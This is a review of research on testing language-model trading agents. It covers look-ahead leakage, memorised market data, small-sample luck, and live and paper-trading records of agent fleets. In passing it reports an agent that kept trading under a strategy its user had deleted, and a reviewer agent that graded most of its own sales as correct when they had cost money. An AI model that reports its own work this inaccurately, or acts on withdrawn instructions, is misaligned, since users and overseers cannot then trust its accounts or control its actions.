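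A live test could answer this by labelling each forecast with the market's volatility on the day the model made it. The label must not depend on what happened next. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a crash every week for 100 weeks, and crashes happen in five of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but a tester who put only the five crash weeks in the "turbulent" group would find that every 5% forecast in that group came true.

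### From probabilities to trades

A yes-or-no question leaves out most of what a trader needs to know about a return. If a share has a 55% chance of gaining 1% and a 45% chance of losing 2%, buying it loses 0.35% on average. An agent that buys whenever a rise is more likely than a fall could therefore lose money even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

Metaculus also asks for full probability distributions, for example of the American petrol price in a given month. In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals by an average of 3.5 points on these numeric questions, but there were fewer than 30 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. For these, forecasters give the values that an outcome has a given chance of staying below.

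Matching the market's accuracy does not produce a profit. An agent that agrees with the price has no reason to trade, and would lose the fee if it did. On ForecastBench's market questions, an agent could earn a good score just by repeating the price. *Foresight Arena* (2026) shows that when the market is well calibrated, an agent's advantage in Brier score is roughly its resolution minus the market's resolution, minus its own calibration error. The paper estimates this advantage at only 0.01 to 0.03 even for successful agents. GPT-5 matched the market's Brier score in Prophet Arena, but a simple betting rule based on its forecasts returned only 94 cents for each dollar staked.

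Market prices have weaknesses. A study of about one million questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some important subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). An agent less accurate than the market overall could still profit if it could tell when the price was wrong. Tao and colleagues tested for this ability by simulating a bet whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. The price then tended to move further from the forecast.

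## Backtests on past market data

Backtesting is the usual way to test a trading agent, and a backtest can cover a much longer period than ForecastGym's two weeks of questions.

Wang's benchmark, which covers 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, illustrates how a backtest works. After the close of every fifth trading day, a program generates a prompt with prices, indicators, headlines and the state of the account. The model returns a list of purchases and sales. The program fills these orders at the next morning's opening prices, deducts costs and updates the account. This repeats until the data run out.

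A backtest can go wrong in three main ways. Information from after the simulated trading date may leak in through the data or the model's training, which is called look-ahead leakage. The test may leave out trading costs. It may also cover too few months, or use shares that the researchers chose knowing how well they had performed.

### Tomorrow's news in today's prompt

American shares stop trading at 16:00 New York time, but companies often publish results a few minutes later. If a backtest matches headlines to prices by calendar date, the agent can trade at the 16:00 price on news from 16:05.

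Wang measured the effect with a simple trading rule that doesn't use a language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When Wang held back each headline until its publication time and traded at the next open, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

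Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for other leaks of this kind by changing one backtest convention at a time, using share prices from 2016 to 2024. Two conventions inflated results by a large and stable amount. One was to use indicators that average over days before and after the date in question. The other was to trade at the opening price with information from later that day.

A tester can check whether future information has leaked into an agent's prompts by replacing all data after a chosen day with random data. If any earlier prompt changes, there is a leak. In Wang's trials, this check caught all 48 leaks planted in the code only when the chosen day was one when the agent made a decision. With days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

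### What models remember of past markets

Correct timestamps do not help if the model already knows what happened next. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic and market figures, giving only the name of the series and the date. The model's training data end in October 2023. These are its average errors on either side of that cutoff:

| Figure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
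|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Share prices, largest fifth of companies | 11% | 27% |
| Share prices, smallest fifth of companies | 25% | 98% |

A trading agent usually also sees recent prices. When the prompt included the index's previous two closes, GPT-4o's error after the cutoff fell to 0.6%, because the index rarely moves far in a day. The direction of the move is a more informative measure, and the model got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after. If the index moved by 0.7% every day, an agent that was right on 81% of days could almost triple its money in a year without any ability to forecast.

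Newer models have also memorized past market moves. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without supplying any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The correlation between the model's ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes a paper, *Profit Mirage*, in which the best agents lost at least half their backtest performance when tested on data from after the model's training cutoff.

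Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o in its system prompt to use nothing from after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in various quarters. The model answered correctly for 98% of the quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, but for only 40% of the few quarters after the cutoff. When the question itself repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters between 2010 and the cutoff, and answered correctly for 69% of the other 13.

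Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether this second result is the partial success it appears to be. A model with knowledge of 2011 might be forecasting from older data, or it might be giving the sort of wrong answer it associates with a forecaster in 2010. The same goes for a model fine-tuned to "forget" recent years, unless its developers can verify what has changed inside it. A model may also link facts to the wrong dates. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which language models recalled the dates of economic releases only roughly, sometimes missing by several days.

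### Masked names and date-limited models

Many researchers hide company names and dates, which conceals a company's identity better in short texts than in long ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. In the wider sample, it was right 66% of the time for the largest third of companies and 31% for the smallest third. From a single masked headline, it identified the largest companies only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

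A model that cannot name the company may still recognise the period. From a masked report about closed factories and a collapse in travel, it could infer the spring of 2020 and recall the rebound that followed. Wang's "blind" runs hide more than most by replacing tickers with codes, dates with day numbers, and prices with an index that starts at 100. This makes recall harder but does not rule it out.

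The more thorough remedy is a date-limited model, trained only on text written before a given date. A model whose training text ends in 2015 cannot have learned what happened in 2016. But developers have to train such models from scratch, often on less text, and need a new version for each later starting date if they want the agent to keep learning.

The evidence on how well these models trade is thin. Finance Alliance's *The Hidden Danger of Look Ahead Bias in Financial LLMs* describes the Look-Ahead-Bench benchmark, in which the largest date-limited model beat buy-and-hold by more than 7% in both test periods, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Ordinary models may show the opposite pattern because, as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Your LLM's Alpha Might Be Mere Memorization* points out, bigger models can memorise more. But two periods are very few. If a strategy's lead over the market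 has a volatility of 15% a year, an average lead of 7% a year would take about 12 years to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.645 standard errors.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent skill depends on memorisation. The test can expose a contaminated result, but it cannot show what an uncontaminated model would have forecast.

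### Testing only on recent months

The simplest way to avoid memorised data is to start the backtest after the model's training ends. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade the stocks of 20 large American companies from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each day, each agent received opening prices, recent news and its own past trades, chose some stocks to study more closely, and decided whether to increase, reduce or keep each position.

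An equal holding of all 20 shares returned 0.4% with a maximum drawdown of 15.2%. Eight of the 13 models returned more, up to 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns. These figures do not match the claim in the paper's abstract that most models struggle to beat buy-and-hold.

These figures are still weak evidence of skill. Kimi-K2, which ranked first on a combined score for return and risk, beat buy-and-hold by 1.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of its return across three runs was 1.7 points. The simulation also left out trading costs. It covered only 82 trading days, and over a period that short, a strategy with no edge would show an annualized Sharpe ratio above 2 about one time in eight.

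Benchmarks that use recent data also need regular updates, because newer models may have been trained on text about the test period. A model released in 2026, for example, may have been trained on text about the spring of 2025. Results from different test periods are hard to compare. Official cutoff dates may not be fully reliable either, as the inflation experiments suggested.

### Costs, luck and well-chosen shares

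Small costs add up for an agent that trades often. Wang's backtest deducts at least 0.05% per trade. An agent that sold and replaced its whole portfolio every week would pay that 104 times a year, or about 5% of the account.

Luck matters more when developers try many versions of an agent and report the best. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies would therefore show a ratio of about 2.5 on average, which most investors would consider excellent. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) proposes checks for this kind of luck and argues that a hypothesis registered in advance needs less evidence than one found by searching.

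The choice of shares can create a profit before the agent makes any decisions. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. An equal investment in each returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The gap exists because a list of today's largest companies leaves out those that did badly after 2020.

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that reported profits from language-model agents are not evidence that the agents are ready for deployment. One problem it raises is leakage from training data. According to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, the paper proposes six minimum standards for reporting results and advises against letting a language model run the whole process. In its preferred design, the language model extracts information from news, company filings and transcripts, a separate quantitative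 model makes the forecast, and other modules handle calibration, position sizes, risk and execution. A tester could then check the forecasts separately from the trades, which is difficult when one model does everything.

### Two decades of trading in FINSABER

Published tests of trading agents have often been very small. The first published results for FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, covered five stocks over six months. The TradingAgents test covered three stocks over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the FINSABER framework to test whether such results are reliable.

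A repeat of FinMem's backtest for October 2022 to April 2023 produced lower returns than its developers had reported. On Tesla, they reported a return of 61.8%, but the repeat returned 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. On Microsoft, they reported a gain of 23.3%, but the repeat lost 7.1% with one model and gained 12.8% with the other. Holding Microsoft throughout would have returned 21.2%.

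Li, Kim and colleagues ran their main test one year at a time, from 2004 to the start of 2024. At the start of each year, a selection method picked shares from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later failed or left the market. They used four methods: random choice, strong recent returns, low volatility, and good returns with little correlation between shares. Each method picked between 63 and 91 different companies over the two decades, and together they picked more than 100.

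Two agents running on GPT-4o-mini, FinMem and FinAgent, then traded the selected shares. FinAgent also uses tools and reads charts. Thirteen conventional strategies traded the same shares: buy-and-hold, six other simple rules, two statistical forecasters and four reinforcement-learning systems. Each trade incurred a broker's commission. None of them managed a portfolio, so each result is an average over individual shares.

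Buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 on randomly chosen shares, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a price from its own recent values, scored 0.26. FinAgent had the highest annual return of any strategy, 14.0%, on shares with strong recent returns, but its Sharpe ratio there was only 0.10. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that market exposure does not explain.

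### Rising and falling markets

Li, Kim and colleagues also compared the strategies by regime. They called a year "bull" if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, "bear" if it lost at least 20%, and "sideways" otherwise. These are the average Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The claim about rising markets is better supported. The bear-market result seems to come from 2008 alone, since the index lost slightly less than 20% in 2022. The gap between FinAgent and buy-and-hold in 2008 is also small.

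A low Sharpe ratio alone does not show that an agent took too much risk. Suppose buy-and-hold loses 30% with a volatility of 40%, and an agent loses 10% with a volatility of 10%. Ignoring interest, their Sharpe ratios are −0.75 and −1, so the agent scores worse despite losing a third as much. Li, Kim and colleagues do report heavy losses, such as a drawdown of nearly 75% for FinMem on the farm-machinery maker Deere in 2008. But they also set FinAgent's trading preference to "aggressive", which may explain some of its behaviour.

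Labeling market regimes by year can hide a regime shift. The S&P 500 lost a third of its value in early 2020 but ended the year higher, so 2020 counts as a sideways year.

Other benchmarks disagree about which markets suit language-model agents:

| Benchmark | Rising market | Falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Kim and colleagues | Worse than buy-and-hold | Worse than buy-and-hold |
| Chen, Yao and colleagues | Better (May to August 2025) | Worse (January to April 2025) |
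| Wang | Worse than the index (2026) | Smaller losses than the index (2022) |

Wang's agents gained less when the market rose and lost less when it fell because they kept about half their money in cash. In 2022 they held an average of 44% of their accounts in shares. That level of caution depends heavily on the prompt. A single rule, to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, cut the proportion that GPT-5.6 Luna held in shares by 30 percentage points. It therefore makes little sense to call language models cautious or aggressive without describing the prompt.

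The 2020 crash shows in more detail how agents respond to a regime shift. When prices peaked on 19 February, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in shares. They had cut this to 14% by 23 March, the day the market bottomed out, and had raised it only to 42% by the end of June, when most of the recovery was already over. The index had to rise 51% from its low to regain its peak, and the agents had little money invested when that rise began. A forecaster who extrapolates would also sell after a fall and buy back after a rise. However, Wang did not ask the agents for forecasts, and fear of further losses or a reaction to high volatility would explain their trades equally well.

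A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% in the same year and 19.0% in 2026, more than any agent. But it was the best of five conventional rules, and in 2026 the other four all earned less than GPT-5.6 Luna's average of 7.8%. Someone choosing a rule in January would not have known which to pick.

### Altered price histories

Historical prices show only one version of each crisis. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can cope with misleading signals, using past cryptocurrency prices and three altered versions of them. The first version adds random noise to prices and occasional jumps in trading volume. The second also changes trends and adds false breakouts, where a price seems to leave its usual range and then falls back. The third inserts false signals aimed at popular trading indicators. *TraderBench* scores each agent out of 100 based on its return, Sharpe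 ratio, share of winning trades and drawdown.

Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 in every version. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models either hardly traded or bought and held. It seems more likely that they hardly traded, since adding noise to the prices should have changed the volatility and drawdown of any model holding the asset. An agent that stays out of the market is hard to manipulate, but its steady score doesn't show whether it could recognise a false signal.

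Three models that did trade, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2.5, scored about 47 and varied by less than 2.5 points between versions. Gemma3-27B had the highest score on the original prices, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when Yuan and colleagues added noise. Its overall score of 51.7 implies it averaged about 55 on the other two versions. Random noise hurt it far more than signals designed to fool it, which suggests chance played a large part. The whole cryptocurrency test had only six tasks.

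The changes also imitate only the effect of manipulation on a price chart. A fixed price history doesn't capture how a real manipulator can adapt to an agent's reactions, or how the agent's own orders can move the price.

### How much weight poor results deserve

Leakage normally makes an agent look better, so a poor result despite possible leakage is more informative than a good one. Li, Kim and colleagues use this argument to defend their findings, since GPT-4o-mini did badly even though its training data probably covered much of the test period.

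A model's memory of its training data can sometimes make a backtest result worse. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite research in which forecasts from anonymised headlines beat forecasts from the originals, even for dates within the model's training data, apparently because the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its assessment of the news. A model asked to act as an investor in 2007 might also imitate the mistaken optimism of the time, though an agent told to make money should be less likely to imitate past mistakes than one told to play a historical role.

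A stronger objection is that the tested agents were old and simple. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Li, Kim and colleagues could test only agents with public code. That excluded the full version of FinCon, a team of cooperating agents. Its developers had reported better results than FinMem's, but only over eight months.

Wang's study partly answers this, because it includes models from 2026 and measures alpha after removing the effects of the market, company size, growth shares and recent winners. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group almost certainly had no large edge. They also chose shares within a sector no better than chance. An individual model could still be good despite that average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a positive alpha in two of its three blind runs, but the margin of error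 on one run is about ±14 percentage points.

News did not seem to improve the models' returns. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with ones about the wrong company. Chen, Yao and colleagues found that Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, but this difference is well within the variation between its runs.

More reasoning may not be enough to change this. In TraderBench, letting Qwen3-32B think for longer raised its score for finding financial facts by 26 points but its cryptocurrency score by only 0.3. But Qwen3-32B is a fairly small model, and Wang's models were at most mid-sized. Wang's agents also gave a single reply every five days and could not run calculations, read full company reports or test an idea before trading on it. More capable agents that can do all of this may perform better. A convincing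 backtest of one would need either a date-limited model of similar ability or several years of new data. Real-time tests avoid the problem of memory, but most agents in *AI-Trader* (2025) did poorly in those too.

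## Records of agents trading in live markets

In a live test, an agent has to trade before anyone knows the outcome, so memorised prices and misdated headlines can't help it. But most live tests use paper accounts, which follow live prices without using real money. An agent's orders in these accounts cannot move the market and usually fill more easily than real orders would. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), for example, four agents took 2,627 positions, but only 483 involved real orders.

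### Two fleets of agents

The largest live record comes from Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group, the laboratory that built both fleets of agents they studied. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, users deposited real ether (a cryptocurrency) in 3,505 vaults, and an agent traded each vault for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users could adjust five sliders and write a strategy, but only the agents could choose which of 12 memecoins to buy or sell. Memecoins are tokens with no business behind them, so their prices depend mostly on attention. According to the team's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), every agent used the same Qwen model, and the prompt template did not change during the run.

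Only 16.2% of vaults finished with a profit, and the median vault kept about 49% of its value. Fees could explain much of the loss. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that moved its whole account into a token and back 15 times would lose half of it even if prices didn't change. Users as a group did better than the median vault, withdrawing 92% of the ether they had deposited. Larger vaults may have lost less, or kept more of their ether out of the tokens.

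The second fleet, DXAP, traded perpetual futures from 8 June to 15 August 2026. A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price, has no expiry date and lets a trader use leverage. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on the counting method, and about 100 were active at any time. Most had a paper account that started with $10,000. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000 at a standard fee rate. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000.

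Barton and colleagues compared these agents with 1,961 individual traders on the same exchange, Hyperliquid:

| Measure | Agents | Individual traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit (four days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit (one week) | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

The agents' win rate is based on only 353 trades. If those trades were independent, the nine-point gap would be more than three standard errors. But one market move can decide many trades at once, and the agents bet on rises more often, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Applying the same correction here reduces the gap to about 1.4 standard errors. The individual traders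 also came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost heavily and quit. The fleet's loss over seven weeks is therefore better evidence against an edge than the comparison with individual traders.

Real trading would probably have gone worse, because the simulation filled every order at the current price and charged no funding, the regular payments between the two sides of a perpetual future. It also closed failing positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have.

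### Leverage that ignored volatility

The clearest fault was in the size of the agents' positions. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by the asset's hourly volatility over the 24 hours before the trade:

| Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidations | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
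| 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

At 5x leverage, a 20% move against a position wipes it out. A move that size is about 13 daily standard deviations in the calmest group but only 2.3 in the most volatile. An agent would have had to cut its leverage to about 0.9x in the most volatile group to keep its risk the same as in the calmest. The agents kept the same leverage and tended to take larger positions in volatile assets. Liquidations rose from 0.7% to 4.3% of positions, with most of the rise between the first and third groups.

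The 205 liquidations made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. Of the 205, 128 came from agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with the highest trading frequency setting. About 18% of that group's positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all other positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Barton and colleagues therefore attribute the risk to settings that users chose at the start, not to a series of bad decisions. But users who pick the highest frequency may also write more aggressive instructions, so a lower setting might not have prevented all these losses.

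Leverage also depended mostly on the user. Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage, and when a user's strategy specified a leverage level, the agent usually stayed close to it. Making agents calculate their liquidation distance did not change their position sizes. Barton and colleagues conclude that the software should limit leverage when it places the order.

These figures don't directly measure how agents respond to a regime shift. The most volatile group mixes assets that are always volatile with ordinary assets on turbulent days, and the analysis does not follow one asset from calm to turbulence. Still, agents that ignored such large differences in volatility would probably also have ignored a sudden rise in one asset's volatility.

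### What the agents bought

The DXAP agents saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. These nine assets accounted for 46.5% of new positions, whereas random choice would have produced 8.9%. Big movers might attract traders even without a list, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which was not. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for the general effect of rank, being on the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06.

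This is the strongest causal evidence in the record, because assets just above and below the cutoff were otherwise very similar. The financial effect was less clear. Barton and colleagues estimated that following the list cost between nothing and $17,000.

The agents also chased rising prices. They opened positions after a rise of more than 0.75% in an hour about 2.5 times as often as they would have by trading at random times. The assets they bought had risen by an average of 1.37% over the previous four hours, but their average change over the next four was −0.07%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These trades imply a belief that recent rises will continue, much like the forecasts in the experiments on extrapolation. However, many users had asked for momentum strategies, so some agents were just following instructions.

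Barton and colleagues see another fault in how agents closed their positions. 43.2% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours of the trade, but about half of those closed at a loss. If prices moved at random with the volatilities in the table above, about 42% of positions would reach a 3% gain within a day. The temporary gains are therefore not evidence that the agents picked good trades and then failed to take the profits.

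One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. An outdated belief about the market could persist in an agent's notes in the same way. Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less (correlation −0.20), though losses may have prompted the extra notes.

Agents can also make the same mistake at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active Terminal Pro agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. They could not communicate, but they used the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase added to the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 30% to 47% of the tokens that either vault held. However, the agents did not all trade in the same direction, because they had different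 settings and holdings. 92.9% of trades took place in a five-minute period when agents were both buying and selling that token.

### The model or the operating layer?

Barton and colleagues conclude that the operating layer determines an agent's behaviour more than any decision in the model's written reasoning. In Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest setting of the activity slider traded in 2.8% of turns, and those at the highest traded in 16.8%. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% to 95% of the available ether.

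Small changes to the prompt also affected the agents' explanations and trades. In tests before the launch, moving a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. In another test, a token called DOGPANTS crashed because the game was about to eliminate it, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holders were due compensation, so keeping the token could have paid better, but the prompt mentioned the crash first. After the developers put the compensation first, the share of ether that the agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

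The model hardly varied within the live fleets, so their records can't show how much it matters. Every Terminal Pro agent used the same model, and on one day in July, 86 of the 91 active DXAP agents used Qwen 3.7 Plus. Barton and colleagues therefore gave three leading models the same 416 saved situations from seven days of trading. They measured each model's regret, meaning how far its choices fell short of the best achievable return. All three averaged between 2.63 and 2.64 percentage points, far too close to rank them. When the models had to choose a trade, their picks were no better than chance. Running the test cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen 3.7 Plus.

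So a different model probably would not have rescued this fleet. But the tie doesn't show that models are equally good at trading. If nobody can predict these assets' short-term movements, the best and worst forecasters will get the same score. DX Research Group also develops operating layers, which gives it an interest in finding that they matter most. In its favour, it reports heavy losses in its own systems and has retracted three earlier findings.

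### Tests across more models and markets

Other researchers have compared models in live markets, usually over shorter periods. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models each managed a portfolio of shares and another of bets on Polymarket. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena in which models traded American shares. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on a University of Hong Kong test in which ten models traded mainly currencies.

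The longest of these tests included only one system, Steward, in which nine language-model agents jointly manage a portfolio. Feng, Lau and colleagues (*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, 2026) ran it on a paper-trading account.

| Test | Markets | Duration | Agents' returns | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin, ether | August–September 2025 | −12.7% to +10.7% | +14.8% |
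| Yu and colleagues | 15 American shares | 50 trading days, August–October 2025 | +1.8% to +6.3% | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten Polymarket questions | Same 50 days | −57.6% to +20.5% | Not applicable |
| Jiang and colleagues | American shares and funds | Seven weeks, November 2025–January 2026 | GPT-5 −1.0%, DeepSeek-V3 +14.2% | +4.3% |
| HKU Business School | Currencies, a share index, precious metals | Six weeks from April 2026 | −15.1% to +9.9% | Not reported |
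| Feng and colleagues | American shares and funds | 102 trading days, April–September 2026 | +5.0% | +12.4% |

Agent Market Arena's results do not support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that agents consistently outperform buy-and-hold. Assuming an equal amount of money in each of the four assets, the best of the 20 combinations returned 10.7%, less than the 14.8% from holding all four. No combination beat holding Tesla, which rose 46.9%. Most beat holding BioMarin, but its price fell 6.9%, so an agent that never bought it would have done the same.

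Qian and colleagues also find that an agent's design matters more than its model. One design, HedgeFundAgent, had the same returns to two decimal places with all five models in every market over two months. They attribute this to the way it combines many sub-agents, but such an exact match suggests that the choice of model had no influence on its trades, perhaps because of a fixed rule or a fault. Including it may therefore make models look less important than they are. The model mattered much more in another design, TradeAgent, which gained 21.9% on Tesla with Gemini 2.0 Flash and lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1.

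In LiveTradeBench, all 21 models made money on shares, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents' decisions used current information by calculating what they would have earned if each decision had taken effect some days later. Delays reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2%. On shares, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%, so the agents' day-to-day timing apparently added nothing.

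Rankings also changed from test to test. DeepSeek-V3 had the best return in Jiang and colleagues' arena, while a later version, DeepSeek V3.2, did worst in the Hong Kong test. V3.2 made more than 1,000 trades in six weeks and used relatively high leverage. HKU Business School found that neither frequent trading nor greater risk reliably led to better returns.

### How agents responded when markets turned

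These tests include several sudden falls and recoveries, but none was designed to follow agents through a lasting regime shift. In LiveTradeBench, the average cash allocation fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days as technology stocks rose in late August. It rose sharply on 10 October, when Nvidia and Amazon fell more than 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already held a lot of cash, lost the least that day, but its return over the full 50 days was the second-lowest of the 21 models.

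GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sold shares after prices fell in November 2025 and missed much of the recovery, according to Jiang and colleagues. Wang's agents behaved similarly in the backtest of the 2020 crash. Jiang and colleagues blame the models' tendency to repeat the market consensus, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Steward avoided the largest fall in any of these tests. A fund of semiconductor shares lost 24.6% between 22 June and 29 July 2026, while Steward lost 0.3%. But Steward had already sold its semiconductor shares in May, so this was not a quick response to a regime shift. Steward was also cautious, with an average of only 56% of its money invested, and it returned 5.0% over the whole test. Putting 56% in an index fund and the rest in Treasury bills would have returned 7.5%.

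Steward also forecast whether the market would rise or fall the next day. It was right in 37% of its 38 forecasts, while always predicting a rise would have been right 54% of the time. With so few forecasts, random guessing would do this badly about one time in 14. The agent that reviewed trades each evening graded 134 of 163 sales as correct. Yet the agents made a total profit of $800 on the shares they chose to sell, and keeping those shares would have earned another $19,900. Feng and colleagues therefore measure results with code rather than the agents' own grades.

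A trading agent's profits may not come from its language model. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that their paper account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. Although the system was designed to use language models as analysts, the account ran on fixed backup rules throughout and mainly bought shares that had recently risen. Its maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund. A simulation of the account returned 25.8 percentage points more than the account did over the same dates, partly because of a period without fills and shares left over from earlier trades. This gap is another reason to be cautious about backtests.

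### Trading contests and AI-run funds

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, removes some of the doubts about simulated trading. In its first season, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency perpetual futures. In later contests, eight AI systems traded American technology shares for two weeks. The combined portfolio lost about a third of its money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to STheadline's *AI炒股蝕多賺少？* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The contests included tasks that called for high leverage, so the losses don't show how the models would have traded by default. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says the models chose the wrong position sizes, timed their trades badly and traded too often.

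An investment fund's record includes real fees and, if audited, returns that outsiders can trust. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that uses AI systems as analysts, publishes results for their earnings forecasts. STheadline reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of changes in earnings expectations 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. A fund could forecast earnings well and still trail an index, because a share can fall after good earnings if investors expected better.

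### What a short record can prove

Even an audited return proves little if the record is short. By the earlier formula, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.45 after 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year. The table shows the chance that such an agent would pass the usual 1.645 threshold:

| Length of record | Expected t-statistic | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
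| 21 trading days | 0.29 | 9% |
| 50 trading days | 0.45 | 12% |
| 102 trading days | 0.64 | 16% |
| One year | 1.00 | 26% |
| 6.2 years | 2.49 | 80% |

A 50-day test therefore barely distinguishes a good agent from a worthless one, which would pass 5% of the time, and failing the test is almost no evidence against an agent. The same calculation applies to returns above an index, but it uses the volatility of the difference between the agent's return and the index's return instead of the agent's volatility.

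As with backtests, picking the best of many results favours lucky ones. If 21 worthless agents traded independently and each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 66%. Over 50 days, the return on a share portfolio with typical volatility would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst models in LiveTradeBench. The models held many of the same shares, so they shared some of that luck, but differences of a point or two are still very weak evidence that one model is more skilled than another.

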